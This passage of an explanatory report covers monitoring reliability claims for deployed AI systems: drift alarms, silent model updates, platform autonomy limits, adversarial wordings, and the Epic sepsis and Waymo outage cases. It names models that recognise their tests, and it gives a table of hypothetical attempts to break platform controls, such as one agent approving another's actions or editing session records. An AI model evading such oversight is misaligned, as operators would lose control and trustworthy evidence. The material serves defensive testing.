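Suppose a company uses a classifier to decide whether refund requests are on time, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 93% when the deadline changes. The classifier is as confident as before, so the filter still estimates 98%. If $m$ is one percentage point and the filter's estimate has no error on the test data, $m'$ is 1 − 5 = −4 points. The filter would then require an estimated accuracy four points above the original, so it would return "inconclusive". But the company can calculate $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ only by labelling some new cases, and without those labels the filter could easily return "suitable".

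Pouget and colleagues limit the method to classifiers and covariate shift. The company could therefore use the filter on the component that classifies disputes by type, but not on the billing assistant's advice, which is free text.

### A few labels and many predictions

*Prediction-powered risk monitoring* uses a few correct labels to correct a large number of automatic ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In billing terms, experts grade a small random sample of conversations each day, and an LLM judge grades those and many others. The estimated failure rate for the day is

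$$\hat r = \bar y + \eta\,(\bar g_U - \bar g_L),$$

where $\bar y$ is the experts' failure rate on their sample, $\bar g_L$ is the judge's rate on the same conversations, $\bar g_U$ is the judge's rate on the others, and $\eta$ controls how much the judge counts.

Suppose experts find serious failures in 3% of their sample, while the judge flags 5% of that sample and 4% of the other conversations. The difference in the judge's rates suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more failures than the other conversations. With $\eta$ = 1, the estimate is 3% + (4% − 5%), or 2%.

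To turn these estimates into an alarm, the method:

1. calculates an upper bound on the original failure rate before release;
2. averages the daily estimates since release;
3. calculates a lower bound on that average which holds at all times simultaneously;
4. raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the original upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however bad the judge is and however the environment changes. This guarantee requires at least one expert grade in every period, random sampling of both groups from that period's conversations, and a value of $\eta$ chosen using only earlier data. Because the expert grades are current, the method can also detect a concept shift.

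The gains over using expert labels alone were modest. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a small language model harder questions from round 200 onwards, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per round. The average error passed the permitted level at round 280. The alarm came about 220 rounds later, compared with 250 using labels alone. In an image test, the delay fell from 200 rounds to 160, and a method without any new labels never raised the alarm. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much higher than the 5% a company might want.

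The alarm comes sooner with a better judge. On average, it came at round 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at round 509 with a small open model. The gain is limited when failures are rare. For the earlier hypothetical judge, which catches 90% of serious failures and flags 2% of other conversations, the best $\eta$ is about 0.45 when the true failure rate is 1.8%. Even with unlimited unlabelled conversations, using this $\eta$ reduces the variance by only about 40%. If the judge is poor and $\eta$ is too high, the alarm can come later than with labels alone.

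Averaging since release can also hide a recent problem. After three months at 1.8% and one at 3.6%, the average is only 2.25%.

### Alarms that stay valid however often one looks

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current failure rate instead of the average since release. They reverse the bet described earlier for acceptance testing, so the company now bets that the failure rate is *above* a limit $\epsilon$. After $t$ graded conversations, its imaginary $1 has become

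$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the outcome. The alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches $1/\delta$. If the failure rate never exceeds $\epsilon$, the chance of this ever happening is at most $\delta$, even if someone checks after every conversation. In the experiments, a simple running average gave too many false alarms. The bets kept them under control but took longer to detect real problems.

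Suppose the billing company wants to detect a rise from 1.8% to 3.6%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each serious failure doubles the money, each other conversation reduces it by about 1.8%, and the alarm goes off at $20. If the rise has happened before the bet starts, the average number of graded conversations needed is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{0.036\ln\frac{0.036}{0.018}+0.964\ln\frac{0.964}{0.982}} \approx \frac{3.00}{0.0071} \approx 420.$$

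The true average is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually takes the money past $20.

If the company audits a random 1% of conversations, it needs 42,000 conversations to collect 420 grades. At 10,000 conversations a month, that takes more than four months, longer than the three months for which the claim is valid. By then the assistant would have failed seriously about 1,500 times. Auditing 10% would reduce the delay to about two weeks.

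This alarm shows only that the failure rate is above 1.8%, and the claim allows up to 2.5%. If the rate were 3.6%, the company would need about 1,370 grades on average to show that it exceeds 2.5%. The company could run both bets, investigate if the 1.8% bet raises an alarm, and suspend the claim if the 2.5% bet does.

A rise that comes later takes longer to detect, because the bet loses money while the assistant is working well. After 500 graded conversations at 1.8%, the original $1 would typically have shrunk to about six cents, and getting back to $1 would take about 400 more grades at 3.6%. The company could instead start a new bet each month and divide the 5% among the three months. Each month's alarm would then go off when that month's bet reached $60, and detecting a rise at the start of a month would take about 575 grades.

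### Using changed inputs to decide what to grade

A company can also save labels by grading more conversations only when the inputs look unusual. Cao's rule uses unusual inputs to trigger intensive labelling, but raises an alarm only on the basis of the labels. Cao tested it on two prediction tasks based on US survey data, with labelling budgets of 0.2% to 1%. When a harmful change also shifted the inputs, the rule detected it 3 to 19 times faster than the best of three rules that used only past labels, and the advantage was largest with the smallest budget.

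The input-based rule does badly when the inputs stay the same. On one task with a 0.2% budget, it missed the rise within 200,000 rounds in all 500 runs. A rule based on past labels missed it in two runs, and the two rules combined missed it in 49. The input-based rule also responds to harmless shifts. On the DC data, where the income model had become more accurate, it triggered requests for more than 99% of the labels.

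The billing company could therefore run a random 10% audit continuously and raise it to 50% for a few days when the mix of disputes changes. It should cap the extra grading beforehand. If it grades a larger share of some kinds of dispute than others, it also has to weight the results accordingly.

### When the system changes behind the same name

A buyer may not know that its supplier has changed the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a name that kept a customer on one fixed version. None published enough information for an outsider to check that the model in use was the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it to newer models.

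*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Once an hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to a model and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. No provider confirmed any of them. The researchers contacted four providers, and two replied that they could not share details.

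At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities the test needs. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the assistant has got worse, so the company should respond to an alarm by running a sample of billing conversations.

A single failed test is weak evidence that a provider has silently changed something. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but random variation between runs could also explain the failure. Running the same test 20 times on each day would have helped to tell the two apart.

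### Which changes end the claim

The billing claim should specify in advance how each change would affect it, as the invalidation list in an Agent Reliability Profile does. These rules are hypothetical.

| Change | Effect on the claim | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, wider permissions or a weaker safeguard | Void | A full acceptance test |
| New standing instructions or document search | Void, unless the change can affect only some disputes | A full test, or a partial one |
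| New refund rule | Suspended for missing refunds | New refund tests with updated answers, and a check on other disputes |
| Mix of disputes outside the stated range | Suspended | A new calculation, with more tests of any kind that has too few |
| Alarm showing a failure rate above 2.5% | Suspended for all disputes | A diagnosis, a fix and a full test |
| End date | Expired | A test on recent conversations |

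A partial retest can be much smaller than a full one. Release 1.5 had 45 serious failures in 2,703 test conversations. Suppose 28 of them were in disputes other than missing refunds. With 97.5% confidence, those other disputes add less than 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The 2.5% limit then leaves one point for missing refunds, which make up 25% of conversations, so their own failure rate has to be below 4%. The company could show this with 97.5% confidence by testing 500 new missing-refund conversations and finding at most 11 serious failures. Together, the two results would support the 2.5% limit with 95% confidence.

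This works only if the new rule leaves the assistant's handling of other disputes unchanged. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing LLM systems, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set from changed conditions. It also measures the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes:

$$D = \Pr\bigl[g_{\text{old}}(x)\neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover. If 12 of 500 saved conversations change from an answer to a handover, $D$ is 2.4%, and reviewers can read those 12. The company should first run the old release twice to see how much $D$ comes from random variation alone. $D$ also misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, so the company still has to grade the answers.

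If a supplier changes the model and its instructions together, it is hard to tell which change caused a new failure. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, calls this the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination.

### What carries over to a new model version

The ODD, the operational profile and any test conversations that the supplier has not seen are still useful for a new model version. The audit of the LLM judge needs to be repeated at least in part, because the new model may make mistakes that the judge tends to miss.

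Using the old failure counts is more controversial. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions of machine-learning software as probably infeasible, because the models are so hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues allow it if the assessor can state at least a partial belief about how the failure rates before and after the change compare.

More old evidence cannot make up for doubt about that belief. In the earlier example of a car facing a new season, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated that adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season to 200 from the new one raised confidence in the claim only from 84.4% to 89.9%. They considered a changed environment and left changes to the system for future work.

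For a billing assistant, running a new test of 2,703 conversations will often be easier than justifying the reuse of old counts. Reuse is easier to justify for cars, where a new test might take tens of millions of miles.

### Running the service while the claim is suspended

The company needs a fallback before the first alarm. If a new release caused the problem, the company can restore the previous one, provided that the supplier still offers that model and the reliability claim for it still holds. If the refund rule has changed, restoring an old release won't help, but the company can send disputes about missing refunds to staff and let the assistant continue with the others. If nobody knows the cause, staff should approve every answer or take over entirely.

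Staffing may decide which of these is possible. If a person needs 10 minutes per dispute, taking over 2,500 refund disputes a month requires about 420 hours, or roughly three full-time staff. Taking over all 10,000 conversations at the same pace requires about 1,670 hours, or 11 staff. A company that can spare only three people should arrange extra help in advance or limit how many customers the assistant serves. Otherwise, managers will be under pressure to keep the assistant running after an alarm.

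## Where claims tied to a context break down

A reliability claim can be misleading if the model recognises its tests or is updated without notice. Other problems arise because the claim is tied to a context.

### Systems with no fixed task

The hypothetical billing assistant handles only billing disputes, so the company can list the kinds of dispute and estimate how common each one is. Users ask a general assistant for help with contracts, recipes, spreadsheets and other things, and nobody can list everything they will ask.

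Claims tied to a context are even harder to make for platforms on which employees build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues describe one at Stripe, a payments company, that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees build agents on a platform called Eliza. On these platforms, the available tools can differ from session to session and the agents change continuously, so an operational profile would soon be out of date.

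Hsu and colleagues argue that an ordinary Agent Reliability Profile of a whole platform would be too broad to commit anyone to anything. They propose a *Platform Baseline Profile*, which states limits on what any session can do rather than a success rate. Under this profile, no session may act with more autonomy than a stated tier unless it passes a stated gate, such as a person's approval. Software makes prohibited types of action unavailable, so the limit doesn't depend on a written policy. No session can reach data outside its authorised context.

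Because the claim covers every session, one breach disproves it, and random testing provides little support for it. Even 10,000 clean sessions would show only that the breach rate is probably below 0.03%, which could still mean up to 300 breaches in a million sessions. Assurance therefore has to come mainly from how the platform's control software works, which testers then try to break. The platform needs six properties, and testers target each one. The attempts in the table are hypothetical.

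| Property | How a tester might try to break it |
|---|---|
| A maximum autonomy tier, enforced in software | Have one agent approve another agent's actions |
| A closed list of tools, with versions and entry standards | Add an unlisted tool during a session |
| A permanent record of what each session could do | Edit the record afterwards |
| Separation of data between contexts | Ask one team's agent for another team's customer files |
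| Version control | Change a tool without changing its version number |
| A map of which agents depend on which components | Update one tool and see whether the right Profiles lapse |

Each agent on the platform still gets its own Profile, which includes the platform's limits among its safeguards. If the platform's claim fails, all the Profiles that rely on it become void. This deals with faults the agents share. For example, a login template that grants too much access would affect every agent, but might not appear in any agent's own Profile.

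A ceiling shows only that the agents are contained, not that they do their work well. An agent with permission to email customers could send 10,000 of them the wrong refund deadline without breaching it. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential prices and write to outsiders could email the prices to a competitor. A company can also state a failure rate for an agent with a narrow task, but for a general assistant it can do this only for the uses it has identified and tested.

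### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A failure rate weights each demand by how often it occurs in ordinary use. Suppose that 5% of the time, one strange wording makes the billing assistant promise a refund the customer is not owed. If only one ordinary conversation in a million contains that wording, it adds 1 in 20 million to the failure rate, and an acceptance test would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers the wording can use it in 100 conversations. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

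The company can make a separate security claim that specifies what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as a success. It can then hire skilled people to attack the assistant. An Agent Reliability Profile does not record whether an agent's cybersecurity is adequate, so it cannot replace these steps.

Limiting each account to three attempts cuts the attacker's chance of success to 14%, but an attacker with ten accounts still has a 79% chance. A stronger defence is to have ordinary software check every promised refund against the account before the customer sees the promise.

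Even a good security test doesn't give the probability that the next attack will fail. If the hired testers find nothing in 200 hours, that result depends on their skill as well as on the assistant. Someone may publish a better attack technique the following week.

### Use that changes after release

People may use a system differently once they have it. According to Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, the proportion of users who delegate day-long tasks to AI (measured by how long a person would need) is almost ten times what it was at the start of 2026. The growth may partly reflect better models, so it doesn't show that failures have become more common. But a test based on January's tasks would have included few tasks this long.

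heise online's *AI Use* describes an Anthropic study of two million records from November 2025. People mainly delegated complex tasks, and the AI succeeded on 66% of those, significantly less often than on simple ones. An AI system analysed the records, so the success rate depends partly on its judgement.

Supervision also changes as users gain experience. The share of Claude Code sessions in which every action is approved automatically rises from about 20% to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be replacing step-by-step approval with a different kind of checking, but these figures don't show which kind catches more mistakes.

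Harder work and weaker checking multiply each other's effects. At company 1, the hypothetical assistant A fails in 1.85% of 10,000 monthly conversations. If all these failures are serious and reviewers catch half, about 93 get through. Suppose the assistant does not change, but staff start sending it difficult cases, which doubles the share of foreign-currency disputes to 10%. Suppose also that reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 20% of its failures. The failure rate rises to 2.8%, and about 224 serious failures get through each month, more than the 125 the company can tolerate.

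The company can respond by counting disputes of each kind and regularly planting errors to test its reviewers. There is also some evidence that use doesn't change enough between releases to make forecasts useless. In the study by Williams and colleagues, changed conversations were not the main cause of the largest forecast errors.

That study compared one chat model with its successor, though, and its simulation did not capture how users adapt to a model over several turns. Launching a system for the first time, or giving it a new ability such as issuing refunds, could change user behavior much more than replacing a model with its successor.

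### Groups hidden in an average

Suppose the billing assistant fails seriously in 1% of conversations with 96% of customers and in 30% of conversations with the other 4%. If all customers use it equally often, the overall rate is

$$0.96\times1\% + 0.04\times30\% = 2.16\%.$$

The rate of serious failures is below the 2.5% limit, so the claim is true. But more than half of those failures affect one customer in 25, who would be right to call the assistant unreliable.

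Setting a limit for each group as well as for the average would help only if the testers knew which groups to check. In a test of 2,703 conversations, the badly served group would have about 108 conversations and 32 failures, which anyone who looked at that group would notice. But the test records might not show who belongs to it. For example, they might not record that a customer's account is left over from a merger or that the customer uses screen-reading software.

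The company can look for such a group without knowing what its members have in common. It takes the roughly 58 customers whose test conversations failed and grades another conversation with each of them. If every customer had the same 2.16% risk, it would expect about one more failure. With the hidden group, the expected rate among these customers is

$$\frac{0.96\times0.01^2+0.04\times0.30^2}{0.0216}\approx17\%,$$

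or about ten failures. Reviewers can then look for what these customers share. They may find a difficult kind of dispute rather than a type of customer, but that would also be useful. The method won't work for people who use the assistant once and never return, and a very small group could still escape notice.

### Choosing the context afterwards

Narrowing a claim after a failed test can be sensible, but it can also turn luck into evidence. Suppose a supplier divides its results into 20 slices, such as duplicate charges on weekdays or refunds for new customers. In every slice, the true failure rate is exactly 2.5%, so none meets the claim. If the slices don't overlap and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

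$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

The supplier can then present that slice as the context it intended all along. A buyer who saw only the successful result would find no error in the calculation.

If the supplier lists the slices beforehand, it can divide the 5% risk among them, and each slice then needs 237 clean conversations under the zero-failure plan instead of 119. Or it can use the first results to choose promising slices and test those again on new conversations. A slice at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the second test, and the chance that any of the 20 passes both tests is about 4.9%.

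Williams and colleagues had registered their main test in advance, so they could not replace it with the subsets on which their simulation did better. Registration works only if outsiders can see everything the supplier registered, because a supplier could otherwise run 20 private tests and publish only one. The buyer's best protection is a new test on its own conversations, in a context the buyer chose.

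### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis shows how much a result can depend on definitions. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells medical-record software, released the model, which repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model was based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

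Researchers usually judge such models by the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

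The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differing definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently from theirs.

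The claim therefore failed on what counted as a correct prediction and when the prediction had to arrive. A hospital wants a warning before its doctors suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients that measured the effect of timing directly. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole stay counted. This fell to 62% with only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model may partly have been detecting the doctors' own suspicions.

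The 2021 study differed in its definitions, hospital and patient dates all at once, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the definitions. It also does not show that the model harmed anyone.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, an improvement on the old model's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. These results roughly agree with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

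The second version still needs a reliability claim specific to each health system. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected. The AUROC also depends on the unit of measurement. At Michigan, it was 0.82 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.72 when every prediction during the stay counted separately.

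The model's alerts may also have influenced these results. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, and the patient would then count as a correctly predicted case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested the second version against three established definitions of sepsis, and its AUROCs were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 on the same 198,494 encounters. A supplier could choose its definition after seeing those results and advertise the AUROC of 0.94.

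The model scored 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases under that definition. Most people in the study went home from the emergency department, and few of those people had sepsis. The overall figure therefore largely reflected how well the model separated very sick patients from people well enough to leave, whereas a doctor on a ward has the harder job of telling which sick patients have sepsis.

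### Copies that fail together

An average can also hide how failures are spread over time. Suppose the billing assistant hands over an average of 5% of its conversations to staff. At about 333 conversations a day, staff would receive around 17 a day if the handovers were spread evenly. But the average would also be 5% if the assistant handed over every conversation on one day in 20, because its policy search had broken, and none on the other days. Staff would then receive 333 on the bad day.

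For $N$ conversations with a handover rate $r$ and a correlation $\rho$ between any two, the variance of the daily total is

$$N\,r(1-r)\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation is about 4 handovers a day. A correlation of 0.1 between them raises it to about 23. Running many copies of one model makes such correlations likely, because every copy has the same weaknesses and may use the same documents and tools.

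The company can also claim, for example, that staff will receive more than 50 handovers on fewer than 1% of days. But it would need 299 days without an overload to support this with 95% confidence, even if the days were independent. It can get evidence sooner by switching off the policy search during a rehearsal. A backup model from another supplier would also help, except where both models rely on the same faulty document.

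### Waymo in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In the December outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

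In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

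A backlog can form quickly. If remote workers could answer 50 requests a minute and 45 arrived, waits could stay short. If 60 arrived, the queue would grow by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars would be waiting, and the last of them would wait 12 minutes. These figures are hypothetical, as Waymo has not published its actual request rates.

The support around the cars was the part of the context that failed. An uncertain car can safely ask for help if someone answers promptly, but when many cars ask at once, the answers come late and the waiting cars block the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

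The 7,000 crossings provide much less evidence about the fleet than about a single car, because for the fleet they all belong to one outage.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. Officials identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's emergency line, mostly on hold. Firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at about 2:20 p.m., before the evening surge, so the surge did not cause every problem.

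These records don't provide a failure rate. Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 crossings would not give one, because many of the stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo also did not disclose how long each stop lasted or where. The city believes its own count is too low, and it had trouble separating the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage. Neither filing compares the robotaxis with human drivers in the same conditions.

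Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars notified of a regional outage no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights. This should remove one shared cause of failure, but others have appeared. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

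San Francisco has asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with city agencies. An exercise can overload the remote workers on purpose, which months of ordinary driving may never do, but it can test only the emergencies that the planners think of.
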